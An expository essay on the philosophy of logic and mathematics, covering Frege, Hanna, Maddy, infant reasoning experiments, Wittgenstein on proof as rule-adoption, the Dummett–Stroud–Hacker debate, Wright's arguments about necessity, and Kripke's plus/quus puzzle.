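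Remmel Nunn (1978), whose answer the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, suggested that we compare ourselves to a computer with a mistake in one of its basic rules. The computer could never detect the mistake, because it would use the same rule to look for errors. We can suppose that we are in a similar position without being able to spell out the alternative logic. Yudkowsky's person with the damaged brain, who is sure that 2 + 3 = 6, is in much the same position. But in both stories somebody outside can recognise the mistake. The stories make it plausible that there could be thinkers with different laws of thought, which Frege could accept, but not that each set of laws is correct for whoever has it.

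Frege's diagnosis of insanity is less convincing today. Some logicians now defend dialetheic logics, which allow certain contradictions to be true without letting every other statement follow from them, and their colleagues argue with them rather than treat them as insane. Frege also conceded that we cannot justify the most basic logical laws, though he denied that "our nature forces us to accept them" was a justification. So he had a good argument that being correct differs from being accepted, but he explained little about what makes the basic laws correct.

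### An innate capacity for logic

Kant held that the laws of logic are rules for how we *ought* to think, whatever people actually do, and that we know them without observation. Hanna's *Rationality and Logic* (2006) combines this idea with modern cognitive psychology. Hanna agrees with Frege and Husserl that logic is not reducible to empirical psychology, but thinks they were wrong to conclude that the two are unrelated.

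Hanna's central claim is that all rational animals, and only rational animals, are born with a mental faculty for representing logic. The faculty contains a single "protologic", which people use to construct every logical system in the textbooks but which is different from all of them. This roughly parallels the theory of the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose ideas Hanna draws on. In Chomsky's theory, children are not born knowing English or Japanese, but they are born with something that lets them acquire either. Likewise, nobody is born with classical or intuitionistic logic, but a classical logician can learn how an intuitionist reasons and even prove theorems in intuitionistic logic.

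Hanna's view explains how people can invent and use other logics, which would be odd if the laws of classical logic were simply the laws of human thought, as crude psychologism holds. Fallacies are not a serious problem for the view, because Hanna distinguishes having a capacity from using it perfectly. A man who loses his temper may reason very badly for an hour and still be a rational animal. Hanna could presumably say that Frege's creatures either built an eccentric system out of the usual protologic or, if they had no protologic, were not reasoners.

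It is less clear that this is a discovery about minds. Hanna counts an animal as rational only if it has, among other things, the concepts of logical necessity and unconditional obligation, so it is not very surprising that all rational animals have something logical in common. Frege's distinction between being true and being taken to be true also still applies. Even if every possible reasoner has to use the protologic, it does not follow that the protologic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A Kantian can reply that we have no idea what it would be to criticise the protologic from a standpoint that no possible reasoner could occupy. This is a fair reply, but it makes the necessity of logic a matter of what thinkers must accept, which is not quite what Frege wanted.

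### Maddy's worldly logic

In *Psychology and the A Priori Sciences*, Maddy begins with the commonsense view that the world contains objects such as stones, apples and cats, which have properties and stand in relations to each other. Physics largely supports this view. An apple is a collection of molecules held together by forces, and it moves as a unit along a continuous path. Some situations also depend on others, as when a coin is on the floor because the cat pushed it off the table. Maddy calls all this KF-structure, after Kant and Frege.

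Wherever the world has this structure, certain inferences are reliable. If an apple is red or green, and it is not red, then it is green, whether or not anyone draws that conclusion. Maddy calls the logic that KF-structure supports "rudimentary logic". According to Sher's *Logical Realism*, rudimentary logic includes the disjunctive syllogism and modus ponens but lacks two rules that mathematicians use constantly. One is modus tollens, which lets us infer "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B". The other is reductio ad absurdum, which lets us infer "not A" when A leads to a contradiction.

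Both rules fail because ordinary descriptions can be neither true nor false. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and some names refer to nothing. If A leads to a contradiction, then A is not true. But A might be neither true nor false, so "not A" may not be true either. The usual version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes supposes that there is a largest prime and derives a contradiction, so it goes beyond rudimentary logic.

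Maddy treats the rest of classical logic as an idealisation, like the frictionless surfaces of elementary physics. We pretend that every name refers to something and that every predicate has a sharp boundary, because the resulting system is far more powerful and the pretence is harmless for most purposes. We have to check whether it is harmless in a particular case. Mathematical proof is therefore less directly connected to the world than the apple example might suggest.

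Finally, Maddy explains why logic *seems* necessary. Humans have primitive mental mechanisms that detect KF-structure, probably because our ancestors lived among objects that had it. These mechanisms make it very hard to conceive of a world without this structure, and we mistake that difficulty for insight that no such world is possible. Like Quine, Maddy treats these as questions for natural science. Maddy's *Wittgenstein* presents the later Wittgenstein as a partial ally because he connected our ways of inferring with natural reactions shared by humans.

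If Maddy is right, logic could fail somewhere, and she thinks it does fail for subatomic particles. The distributive law of classical logic lets us infer "(A and B) or (A and C)" from "A and (B or C)". Let A be the statement that a particle has a certain momentum, B that it is in the left half of a box, and C that it is in the right half. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, "A and (B or C)" can be true when neither "A and B" nor "A and C" is true, because the particle does not have a definite momentum and a definite position at the same time.

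This is the most controversial part of the account. Physicists successfully use classical logic to do the mathematics of quantum mechanics, so one could conclude that "the particle is in the left half or the right half" is a bad description of a particle, and keep classical logic. Maddy could answer that this more or less concedes the point, since the description is bad because particles are not objects with properties in the way that apples are. But a law's being false of particles is different from our having no suitable statements about particles to apply it to.

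The example does help with the worry that the argument is circular because scientists use logic and so might confirm it whatever the world was like. Maddy points out that physicists began with ordinary objects and ended up without them at the quantum level, so the confirmation was not automatic.

Sher also grounds logic in the world but thinks that its necessity is real. The logical word "some" corresponds to the property of being non-empty. If a basket contains three apples and we exchange each apple for a different thing, the basket is still non-empty. Sher calls a property formal if no one-to-one exchange of individuals, including merely possible ones, makes any difference to it. The laws that govern formal properties cannot depend on which individuals there happen to be, so they hold necessarily. This argument assumes that every possible situation consists of individuals that we could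 exchange, which Maddy denies about the micro-world. Maddy also complains that philosophers' "possible worlds" are often very like the models of set theory, which have classical logic built in.

### What infants can infer

Maddy's account requires humans to have mechanisms that detect logical structure. Most of the evidence comes from measuring how long infants look at things, because they tend to look longer at what is new or unexpected. According to research that Sher quotes from Maddy, by about 4 months infants pick out solid, connected objects that move along continuous paths, and expect them to go on existing when hidden.

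By 10 months infants also respond to combinations of features. In one experiment that Maddy describes, infants saw items with five features, three of which always varied together while the other two varied more freely. Afterwards they treated a new item that kept to this pattern as familiar. An item that broke the pattern seemed as new to them as one made entirely of features they had never seen, although they had seen each of its features before. Other infants who had grown used to seeing cats or horses found a dog novel. Maddy takes results like these as signs of sensitivity to "and" and "or".

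Responding to a logical pattern is different from representing it. Maddy's example is a slide rule, which multiplies numbers by adding lengths. This works because of a fact about logarithms, but nothing in the slide rule represents that fact. Likewise, an infant might respond to "cat or horse" without having anything in mind that corresponds to "or". Maddy thinks infants probably do represent simple logical structure, but admits that this is speculation.

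Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018), in *Precursors of logical reasoning*, tested inference more directly in infants of 12 and 19 months. Two objects, say a flower and a dinosaur, ended up one behind a screen and the other in a cup, and the infants could not tell which was where. Then the screen went away to reveal the flower, so the dinosaur had to be in the cup. The infants looked longer when a flower came out of the cup than when the dinosaur did. Bownds (2018), in *Logic in babies*, also reports this result. Before that, when the infants could have made the deduction, their pupils dilated and their eyes moved towards the cup. Adults who watched similar scenes showed much the same signs.

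Jasbi and colleagues (2019) called the experiments clever and accepted the looking times, but pointed out that the results also fit an account on which infants track objects without any logical operations. For example, an infant might keep a mental record of two objects and two places and, once the flower turns up in one place, assign the other object to the other place. This gives the right answer without using "or" or "not".

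Experiments with older children give some support to the doubters. At 23 months, toddlers who see that one of two hiding places is empty go to the other, but they might just be avoiding the empty one. A harder version uses two pairs of cups, with a sticker in one cup of each pair. If the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, its partner certainly holds a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has only a 50% chance of holding one. Children aged 3 to 5 favoured the certain cup, but those aged two and a half did not. It would be strange if one-year-olds had a general grasp of the disjunctive syllogism that children a year and a half older could not use. However, choosing a cup also requires memory and attention that watching a screen doesn't.

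Other evidence favours the logical interpretation. ICREA's *Infants use logic to reduce uncertainty in learning* describes infants who heard an unfamiliar word while facing two objects, only one of which they could name. Even when they were already looking at the unfamiliar object, they glanced at the familiar one and then back, as if to rule it out. In more recent experiments, infants were surprised when an agent acted against a preference that the infants could have worked out only by elimination. A mechanism for tracking physical objects does not obviously explain this result.

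If further work showed that all one-year-olds use the disjunctive syllogism, we would learn that this kind of reasoning comes before fluent speech, and so does not depend on learning words like "or" and "not". That result would not show that the inference is valid, because the experimenters already had to know that the dinosaur must be in the cup to decide which outcome ought to surprise the infants. If infants had instead stared longer at the dinosaur, psychologists would have concluded that infants reason badly or not at all, and no one would have revised logic.

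Maddy accepts this. On her view, psychology explains how we came to have our logical beliefs, while the evidence that they are correct comes from common sense and physics. Inferring that an ability is reliable because it evolved would be a fallacy unless we had independent reason to think the world has the structure in question.

### From three objects to infinitely many numbers

In 1992, the psychologist Karen Wynn reported the best-known experiment on infant arithmetic. Five-month-olds saw a doll on a small stage, a screen came up to hide it, and a hand added a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. Researchers who repeated the experiment had mixed results, and some found no such preference.

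Even if we take the effect at face value, it may not involve numbers. Infants' expectations about hidden objects are accurate only up to about 3, and Maddy reports wide agreement that these expectations are not truly numerical. The infant probably represents "a thing, another thing, and yet another thing", much as the ancestor Ash and Clarke-Doane describe could recognise two lions without thinking of the number 2. Infants choose a box with 3 treats over a box with 1 or 2, but pick at random between 2 and 5. A second mental system handles larger quantities approximately, and can distinguish 2 dots from 3 but not 8 from 9. Other animals have both systems.

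Children learn what "two" and "three" mean between the ages of about two and a half and three and a half, and then realise that each additional object corresponds to the next counting word. They still don't know that the numbers go on forever. In a 1998 study by Patrice Harnett and Rochel Gelman, children of about 6 and 7 did badly when asked whether there was a biggest number. Some explained that you have to stop counting because you need breakfast or sleep. Most of those approaching 8 understood the question as the researchers meant it. The children who benefited most from hints could count beyond 100, and so had seen the same words repeat many times.

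The psychologist Paul Bloom concludes that children first learn that they can always make a longer number word, and infer from this that there is always a larger number. Maddy suggests that this draws on our innate capacity for language, which lets us build ever longer expressions from a small stock of parts. On this account, "2 + 2 = 4" describes ordinary objects, but the infinite series of numbers is something humans picture because of how their minds work. The universe may not contain infinitely many things, but arithmetic does not depend on whether it does.

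The realist's argument about Goldbach's conjecture began from the claim that the number series is a perfectly definite structure. Maddy thinks we need some reason to believe this beyond its seeming obvious, since our brains might make it seem obvious even if it were false. She finds decent but inconclusive evidence that the series is definite enough to settle every question about it, including whether all the even numbers pass Goldbach's test. Humans are biologically similar, so people probably picture the numbers in much the same way. Mathematicians have used this picture for a very long time, and it appears to be coherent. Nobody has found an important question about whole numbers that the usual principles leave open the way the axioms of set theory leave open the continuum hypothesis.

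## Wittgenstein's account of proof as the adoption of a rule

In the notes and lectures on mathematics that he produced after 1929, Ludwig Wittgenstein held that someone who accepts a proof adopts a new rule for describing things rather than learning a new fact. He wrote that the mathematician is "an inventor, not a discoverer". On his account, "2 + 2 = 4" does not describe anything, whereas a realist such as Hardy takes it to describe numbers, and Maddy takes it to describe apples and other ordinary objects.

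Wittgenstein's executors published many of the notes after his death as *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, and the first reviews were harsh. The logician Georg Kreisel called the work "the insignificant product of a sparkling mind", and Paul Bernays complained that it contained no proper mathematical proofs, only calculations and little diagrams. Wright (2025), in *Reflections on Wittgenstein on the Normativity of Arithmetic*, thinks that these critics misunderstood what the book was about. Frege and Russell had looked for axioms to build mathematics on, whereas Wittgenstein wanted to know how the simplest proofs convince anybody, and a sum that a child can do is a better example of this than a deep theorem.

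### Rules that look like descriptions

Many rules are phrased as descriptions, such as the barracks notice "Lights will be out at 22.00" or the statement in a chess manual that the bishop moves diagonally. A soldier who sees a light on at 22.05 concludes that somebody has broken the rule, not that the notice was false.

Hacker (2009), in *Proof in mathematics*, explains how a multiplication could be a rule of this kind. Suppose there are 25 boxes with 25 widgets in each. If you accept that 25 × 25 = 625, you may describe the collection as 625 widgets without counting them. You also have a new test of counting, since anyone who counts the widgets and gets 624 has either made a mistake or lost a widget.

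Wittgenstein did not deny that 25 × 25 = 625 is true, but he thought that calling it true is just asserting it and does not show what kind of sentence it is. Hardy had written that a reality corresponds to mathematical propositions. According to *Later Wittgenstein on ‘Truth’ and Realism in Mathematics*, Wittgenstein replied that this could be a truism, meaning only that we affirm some of these propositions and deny others. If Hardy meant more than that, he had not explained how the correspondence worked.

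If a proof adopts a rule, the rule needs something to regulate. Wittgenstein imagined people who wrote out flawless proofs only to decorate wallpaper, and Hacker doubts that we could say they knew any mathematics. They would be like someone who had seen the standard metre bar in Paris but had never heard of measuring. This view is plausible for multiplication but less so for higher set theory, which hardly anyone uses to describe anything. Hacker has to say that theorems of that kind get their significance from belonging to a system that has uses elsewhere.

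Wright's 1991 paper gives an example of what adopting a rule would involve. You calculate that 26 × 23 = 598. You then measure a rectangular surface at 46 by 52 inches and decide to cover it with tiles two inches square. Twenty-six tiles fit along the longer side and 23 along the shorter, so 598 tiles should cover it. But after you lay all 598, there is still a gap.

You will probably say that you measured the surface wrongly, miscounted the tiles, or bought tiles that were slightly too small. Even if you look for the mistake and never find it, you will not conclude that 26 × 23 is 599 on this floor. You refuse to accept "I measured correctly, the tiles were the right size, I laid all 598, and they did not cover it" as a description of anything that could happen. For Wittgenstein, accepting the calculation as a proof consists largely in this refusal.

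Someone who had never learned to multiply could find the number of tiles by laying them, and 598 would be an ordinary finding about the floor. Once we have the proof, we use the number to test the measuring and the tiles instead of using the tiles to test the number.

We do not treat even our best-supported empirical beliefs this way. Wright (2025) imagines a bowl in which you repeatedly count seven bananas, five apples and no other fruit, but thirteen pieces of fruit altogether. You would sooner believe that you were going mad than that seven and five had made thirteen. People once thought that Euclid's geometry had to be true of physical space, but physicists concluded that it was not when light travelling over enormous distances failed to fit it. Nobody thinks that arithmetic might likewise turn out not to hold for the fruit in some bowls.

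A realist can accept all of this and say that we blame the tape measure because 26 × 23 really is 598, on this floor and everywhere else. So the way we treat the equation does not settle the dispute. To settle it, we need to know what entitles us to treat the equation that way.

### Proofs and experiments

Whether we start with numbers in a calculation or apparatus in a laboratory experiment, we carry out certain operations as carefully as we can and get a result. If we repeat either and get the same result, we have reason to believe that the procedure leads to that result. But after a calculation, we also claim that the procedure *must* lead to it.

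The same marks on paper can serve as a proof or as an experiment. In *Necessity, Caution and Scepticism*, Hale and Wright (1989) debate whether necessity is something we recognise, and Wright describes a man recovering from brain surgery who wants to know whether he can still do arithmetic. The man multiplies 14,563 by 7,621, having already learned from a calculator that the product is 110,984,623. For him the multiplication is an experiment on himself, to find out whether he gets that figure. Somebody else writes down the same lines and takes them to prove that the product is 110,984,623. Both have observed the same digits, so what does the second person know that justifies the stronger claim?

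People are often less certain of a long multiplication than of an experiment that has worked a thousand times, yet they say "must" only about the multiplication. The word therefore expresses a different kind of claim rather than a higher degree of confidence.

We seem to be claiming what philosophers call an "internal relation", one that could not fail to hold between two things while they remain what they are. If a colour is lighter than pink, it is not red, so red is internally related to pink as the darker of the two. By contrast, the position of a red book relative to a pink one is not an internal relation, because either book could be on top. When we accept a calculation as a proof, we take its starting point, steps and result to be internally related. If you start from 26 and 23 and do not reach 598, you have not multiplied correctly.

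Perhaps we know this through a special mental faculty that detects necessity when we read a proof. Wright calls this explanation obscure and ad hoc, and it is hard to disagree, since the only evidence for the faculty is that we say "must". Alternatively, we may have a general insight, independent of observation, that the rules of multiplication can give only one result for any pair of numbers. This is less mysterious but still needs explaining. Wittgenstein thought that we need neither the faculty nor the insight. In his view, we do not accept a multiplication that gives different results on different occasions, and this custom rests on no further insight.

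Wittgenstein wrote that a proof guides us but does not compel us, yet he also thought that it must convince us completely or it would not be a proof. Wright removes the apparent contradiction by comparing proof with humour. We do not choose to find a joke funny, and we cannot make ourselves laugh sincerely at a bad one. A funny joke seems to force the reaction out of us, but few people would conclude that our sense of humour detects comic facts in the world. Similarly, we may feel that a proof leaves us no choice, although nothing we have perceived or understood requires us to say "must".

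Wittgenstein applied this to a proof that consists of a single picture. In the picture, a row of five strokes is drawn above a five-pointed star, and a line joins each stroke to a different point. You can see that these strokes match these points. If you call the row a "hand" and the star a "pentacle", and take the picture to prove that a hand and a pentacle always have the same number, you use the picture as a standard from then on. When five people are arranged as a pentacle and five sticks against a wall are arranged as a hand, you can say that there is a stick for each person without giving out any sticks.

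Wittgenstein said that someone could match them up and have a stick left over, for example by forgetting one of the connecting lines, but that we would then say something had gone wrong. He also admitted that people nearly always get the same result, and that without this regularity the proof would lose its point. So he thought we can adopt such a rule only when there is already a stable pattern in what people find.

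### How a measurement can become a rule

One of Wittgenstein's favourite comparisons, which Wright develops, uses the conversion of inches to centimetres to show how observations could lead to a claim about what *must* be so. One group of people has always measured in inches and another in centimetres, and the two have never met. When they meet, they measure many objects with both kinds of ruler and compare the figures. The ratios cluster around 2.54, with a little scatter because nobody measures perfectly. The groups then adopt the statement "One inch equals 2.54 centimetres".

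The statement that an inch is 2.54 centimetres gives an internal relation between measuring correctly in inches and measuring correctly in centimetres, even though people arrived at it by averaging. It does not mean that objects an inch long have usually turned out to be about 2.54 centimetres long. If a carpenter later measures a shelf as 10 inches and as 26 centimetres, one of the measurements is wrong, and nobody takes the shelf as evidence against the conversion.

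Before they measured anything, they already assumed that there was some fixed ratio between the units, because both are units of length, so they did not observe that the relation was internal. In Wright's phrase, they were "in the market" for an internal relation, and they used the measurements only to decide which one to adopt. Wittgenstein suggests that calculation works similarly. We already insist that 26 × 23 has a single result, and we find that 598 is the best candidate by working it out and checking it.

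Wittgenstein extended the comparison to logic. Bangu (2019), in *Hard and Blind*, discusses a remark about a ruler with inches along one edge and centimetres along the other. To infer one sentence from another is to change from one expression to another, much as you read a length on one edge and then look across to the other. For example, if Alex is sitting on the green sofa, you may say that Alex is sitting on the sofa. Wittgenstein thought that convention, use and perhaps our practical needs make some of these changes right and others wrong. Bangu adds that rules of this kind grow out of extremely stable regularities in how people speak.

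The comparison is helpful, but governments had some freedom in choosing the conversion that we do not have with 26 × 23. In 1959 several English-speaking countries agreed to define the inch as exactly 2.54 centimetres, and they could have chosen a figure that differed in the sixth decimal place without much trouble. If we adopted 599 as the product of 26 and 23, we would also have to change 26 × 20 = 520, or 26 × 3 = 78, or 520 + 78 = 598, or the rule for combining them. The realist will say that these other sums already settled the answer, and most of the argument about Wittgenstein has been about whether they did.

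### Whether we decide to accept a proof

Michael Dummett's 1959 review of the *Remarks* gave the boldest interpretation. Suppose we have accepted some axioms and rules of inference, and somebody shows us a proof that uses them. *Dummett and Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics* (Penco 1994) says Dummett took Wittgenstein to hold that nothing in the wording of the axioms and rules, and nothing in our minds when we accepted them, determines whether we will accept the proof. *On Being Forced to a Conclusion* (Bennett) quotes the consequence Dummett drew, that "at each step we are free to choose to accept or reject the proof". On this reading, if we accept the proof, we make the theorem necessary and count nothing as evidence against it.

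Dummett called this full-blooded conventionalism and did not believe it. A machine can follow rules of inference without choosing anything, so it is unclear where humans would get a freedom that the machine lacks. Philie, in *Wittgenstein on Logical Necessity*, describes another problem, about communication. If we change the meaning of our words whenever we accept a theorem, and nothing makes different people accept the same theorems, then two people who both say "multiply" may soon mean different things by it. Since people do understand each other, their agreement would have to be an enormous coincidence. Philie concludes that the view is absurd and that Wittgenstein did not hold it.

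Dummett's best counterexample concerns the bridges of Königsberg. The city had seven bridges, which connected the two banks of a river and two islands. Five led to one island, and three led to each of the other three areas. Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that nobody could cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. Whenever a walker passes through an area, she uses one bridge to enter and another to leave, so an area with an odd number of bridges must be where the walk begins or ends. All four areas have an odd number, but a walk can begin or end in at most two of them.

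Suppose we learn that a woman crossed every bridge in Königsberg on her Sunday walk, but nobody followed her. Euler's proof entitles us to say that she crossed at least one bridge twice, and Dummett argues that anybody who had followed her would have seen her do it. So the proof seems to be a way of finding out how things are without looking.

Wittgenstein could answer, no doubt correctly, that we would insist on the second crossing whatever the observer reported, and would say that an observer who saw none hadn't been paying attention. But observers who have never heard of Euler would also see a second crossing, though they have adopted no rule that requires one. Wittgenstein can reply that this is the kind of regularity that leads people to adopt the rule. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain the regularity, whereas the realist can.

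### Practices that leave no alternative

Barry Stroud replied to Dummett in 1965. As Philie presents the reply, Dummett had overemphasized Wittgenstein's talk of decisions, since people do not choose their way through a proof. Someone who has learned to add 2 says that 1,002 comes after 1,000, with no real alternative in mind. Stroud explained this by what Wittgenstein called facts of our natural history. Humans react to training in similar ways and share what Wittgenstein called a form of life.

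On this interpretation, necessity depends on facts about people that could have been different, but not on what any individual decides. We can imagine creatures who received the same training and went on differently, but we cannot imagine 2 and 2 making 5, because we would have to imagine it with our own concepts, and in our practice a person who gets 5 has not added.

This view differs from psychologism, though it may sound similar. Frege objected to psychologism because facts about what people accept cannot show that what they accept is true. Wittgenstein took 2 + 2 = 4 to be a rule, not a statement about people. On his account, human nature explains why we find the rule natural but is not evidence for it. Frege would probably have replied that some rules of inference lead from truths to falsehoods and others do not, regardless of which ones we find natural.

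Penco reports that Dummett answered differently. If our shared nature determines in advance what follows from our axioms, then there are necessary truths that nobody has recognised yet, perhaps including some that nobody ever will, and a proof discovers one of them. Stroud's Wittgenstein would then be much closer to his opponents than he wanted to be. If our shared nature does not determine this, our agreement about each new proof is a brute fact, and a theorem becomes a consequence of the axioms only when we accept the proof. Dummett thought Wittgenstein meant the latter.

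It is difficult to find a position between these two options. Philie tries to make room for both Stroud's form of life and Dummett's decisions by suggesting that the decision is whether to take part in the form of life at all. But hardly anybody has ever faced that decision; a child learning to count, for example, does not consider joining a community with a different arithmetic.

### What the decision is about

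Hacker argues that Dummett was right to look for a decision but misidentified it. We decide to use a theorem as an instrument, for instance to describe 25 boxes of 25 widgets as 625 widgets and to reject any count that disagrees. A proof gives us a reason to use the theorem this way by connecting it, as a new rule, with rules we already use. We do not decide whether the theorem is true. Somebody who multiplies 25 by 25 and writes 624 is not exercising a freedom, since we do not call that "multiplying correctly".

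The history of negative numbers is a helpful illustration. European mathematicians argued about them for centuries, and Pascal mocked people who did not understand that if you take four from nothing, nothing remains. Hacker points out that nothing in the arithmetic of ordinary counting numbers forced anyone to accept that a negative number times a negative number is positive. They accepted it because they wanted to keep the distributive law, which allows us to multiply a sum by multiplying each part. With that law and the rule that anything times 0 is 0, we get

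$$0 = (-2) \times (3 + (-3)) = (-2) \times 3 + (-2) \times (-3) = -6 + (-2) \times (-3),$$

so $(-2) \times (-3)$ has to be 6. Hacker calls the extension a free decision, though not an arbitrary one.

Mathematicians do seem to have made a decision here, since they could have refused to multiply negative numbers or given up the distributive law. But only keeping the law seems to have been optional. They did not also choose that keeping it would give 6, and a mathematician who had hoped for −6 would have been disappointed. Hacker distinguishes introducing a new system from accepting a proof within an existing one, so the freedom mathematicians had with negative numbers does not show that they have any freedom in accepting a proof.

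Hacker denies that we discover theorems mainly because, he argues, rules cannot exist before anybody follows them. There was no rule about how bishops move before there was chess. If theorems are rules, it makes no sense to suppose that they already existed for us to discover. Hacker adds that it is equally confused to say that they were true before there were humans, because time does not apply to theorems at all.

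The premise about rules is reasonable, but the conclusion depends on treating whatever follows from our rules as a further rule. For example, nobody followed a rule against the losing reply in noughts and crosses before someone noticed that it lost, but the reply was already a blunder. This is what the realist means by a fact that we discover. Hacker would say that we have made a new connection between concepts and that it only seems to have been there before, but many people will find that harder to believe about a game they have lost.

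Hacker's interpretation also creates a problem for open questions. If a proof helps give a theorem its sense, then nobody fully understands Goldbach's conjecture until somebody proves it, so it is unclear what people who believe the conjecture now are confident about.

### Knowing that a sum has only one answer

Wright invented a character called the Cautious Man to defend Wittgenstein, and his criticism of Wittgenstein starts from the same character. The Cautious Man has checked every step of a proof and found nothing wrong, and he expects anyone who repeats the procedure to get the same result. But he will not say that no other result is possible, because he does not think he is entitled to such a strong claim. If he has made no mistake and misunderstood nothing, he seems to have missed no fact, and the "must" in "this must be the result" expresses a policy that the rest of us have adopted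 and he has not.

The Cautious Man believes everything that the evidence supports and refuses only to accept claims of necessity. This makes him more than a sceptic, which matters because a sceptic can also refuse to believe that there are tigers in India, and nobody concludes from this that the existence of tigers is a matter of policy.

In his 1991 paper, Wright argues that the Cautious Man has misunderstood something after all. Addition is what mathematicians call a function, which means that the same numbers always give the same result. A teacher who explained addition without getting this across would not have explained addition. There is no simpler concept of adding that leaves open whether 4 and 3 might have two different sums. With this in hand, we can justify the "must" without any special faculty:

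1. Any two numbers have exactly one product. Anyone who understands multiplication knows this.
2. I multiplied 26 by 23 as carefully as I could and got 598, and my checks found no mistake.
3. So I have good reason to believe that 598 is the only result that correct multiplication of 26 by 23 can give.

The second step is ordinary observation and could be wrong. In the exchange with Hale, Wright gives the example of spelling "anthropomorphism" backwards. You may well leave out a letter, but you cannot seriously wonder whether the word has two different correct reversals, because someone who wondered that would not know what reversing a word was.

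This also applies to formal proofs. Some rules of inference allow many conclusions from the same premise. For example, we can infer "A or B" from "A" with any sentence as B. But the rule still determines which forms of sentence are allowed, so whether it allows a particular conclusion cannot vary from one occasion to the next.

Wright thinks this might be only a "Pyrrhic victory" for the view that we recognise necessity. We recognise very little, since we have fixed our concepts so that a procedure has only one result and then found out empirically what that result is. Wittgenstein could accept most of that. The remaining disagreement is about whether the requirement of a single result is part of the concept of multiplication, so that everyone who understands multiplication must accept it, or is a custom that someone could understand multiplication without sharing. Wright's argument on that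 question is convincing.

The argument does not obviously cover everything we call necessary. Nothing can be both red and green all over at the same time, but we do not establish this by a procedure with a single result. Wright imagines a man who uses colour words normally and cannot imagine a counterexample, but who thinks reflection might not be the way to settle the question. It is hard to say what he has failed to understand.

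The arithmetical case also raises a difficulty, because we cannot make a procedure a function just by saying that it is one. Suppose a teacher introduces a new way of combining fractions, in which you add the top numbers and add the bottom numbers, and announces that any two numbers have only one result. Combining 1/2 with 1/3 gives 2/5. But 1/2 is the same number as 2/4, and combining 2/4 with 1/3 gives 3/7. The announcement was wrong because of something in the procedure that the teacher had not noticed. Ordinary addition has no such fault, and the realist will say that we did not make this true by defining "addition". Wittgenstein could answer that we would stop using a procedure with this fault, but we would do so only because we had found the fault.

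### Sophie's fingers

Wright's 2025 paper examines how we first become convinced of simple sums, and finds that the problem is worse than it looked. In its example, four-year-old Sophie can count but has not learned to add. She counts to seven along her fingers, starting from her left thumb. She then counts the first four again, starts from one on the next finger, and finds that there are three more. She announces that four and three make seven.

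The child counted some fingers three times, and each count was an ordinary observation. She seems entitled to conclude that these four fingers and these three fingers are seven fingers. But we normally credit her with knowing that four and three make seven always and everywhere, even in situations that break the laws of physics.

Perhaps the fingers do not matter, because Sophie could close her eyes, recite "one, two, three, four, five is one, six is two, seven is three", and reach the same conclusion without counting anything. If both routines are versions of one proof, the proof does not depend on observing fingers. But we would still need to know what the versions have in common and how she gets from that common element to a truth about everything.

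Five matchsticks in a row might convince someone that two and three make five, but accepting that conclusion means going far beyond those matchsticks in that row. It is supposed to hold for the same matchsticks tomorrow, for other matchsticks, for matchsticks scattered over the floor, for bananas, and even for two squeaks and three bangs, which nobody could arrange in a row. A child could sensibly take a more limited view and, when asked about four bananas and three bananas, say that she would need some bananas to find out.

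The most promising explanation that Wright considers uses the difference between a type and its tokens. The capital letter H is a type, and each H on this page is a token of it. You can learn from a single token that every plain capital H has three lines and four right angles, because a mark without these features would not be an H. Perhaps, in the same way, Sophie sees her fingers as a token of a more general type and notices what any token of that type must be like.

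Wright thinks that this explains part of the generality but not enough of it. For example, most people learned what a cube is from pictures and blocks, and have never heard how many edges it has. To count them, they imagine a cube and reason that the top and bottom faces have four edges each and that four more edges join them, which makes twelve. But no one told them that four edges join the top and bottom of *every* cube, and they did not deduce it from a definition, because they were not using one. They seem to have seen it, and "seeing it" was what we wanted to explain. The same problem arises when we take five matchsticks to show something about squeaks and bangs.

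We can derive "if there are exactly four of these and exactly three of those, and nothing is both, then there are exactly seven altogether" from the rules of first-order logic. Like the inference about the two lions, this statement does not mention numbers as objects, and its derivation applies equally to fingers, bananas and bangs. But then the necessity of the sum depends on the necessity of the logic, and Wright's question comes up again about the rules we started from. Also, neither Sophie nor anyone else came to believe the sum through this derivation.

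Wright's earlier argument does not remove the problem either. If Sophie already understands that four things and three things come to the same total whatever the things are, a single count on her fingers is enough to show her which total it is. But her conclusion then rests almost entirely on that prior understanding. The 1991 argument shows that nobody who lacks this understanding knows what addition is, but it does not show what justifies the understanding in those of us who have it.

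A realist might reply that Sophie's ability is unlike any other, so we should not expect to explain it by something more familiar. Wright grants this, but we should still want some evidence that she can detect facts and is not merely strongly inclined to generalise. Zoologists know that bats detect objects by their echoes because they can check independently where the objects are, whereas we have no independent way to check which sums are necessary. Almost everyone's agreement with Sophie does not provide the evidence, since people can share a reaction, such as laughing at the same jokes, without detecting a fact.

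Wright qualifies his conclusion because he has considered only one explanation in detail, and somebody may find a better one. For now, the necessity of simple arithmetic lacks a justification, and there is an alternative. People need to reason together about situations that have not arisen, such as how many tiles a larger floor would take, and for that they need principles that they all hold fixed. Wittgenstein thought that necessary truths seem deep to us because we deeply need conventions of this kind. This explains well why we would treat 4 + 3 = 7 as necessary whether or not it was, but not why the convention never fails when we count actual bananas.

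### Plus and quus

A different argument, about what it is to follow any rule, is often credited with supporting Wittgenstein's view of proof. Saul Kripke made it famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

You have done only finitely many additions in your life. Suppose that none of them involved a number as large as 57. Somebody now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but claims that in the past you used "+" to mean a different function, called "quus". The quum of two numbers is their sum if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. The sceptic concludes that you should have answered 5 to be faithful to what you have always meant by "+".

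This is obviously crazy, but Kripke asks what fact about you makes it false. Your past answers can't, because they were all correct for quus as well as for plus. Remembering a general method, such as counting two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result, doesn't help either, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. He can say that in the past you meant something that agrees with counting except for heaps of 57 or more marbles.

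You were probably always disposed to answer 125, but that is a fact about what you would have said, not what you should have said. People are also disposed to make mistakes when they carry digits, and we do not conclude that they mean some function for which those answers are correct. You are not disposed to give any answer for numbers so long that you would die before reaching the end of them. A special feeling accompanying every addition would not help either, since a feeling does not settle what to do with 68 and 57.

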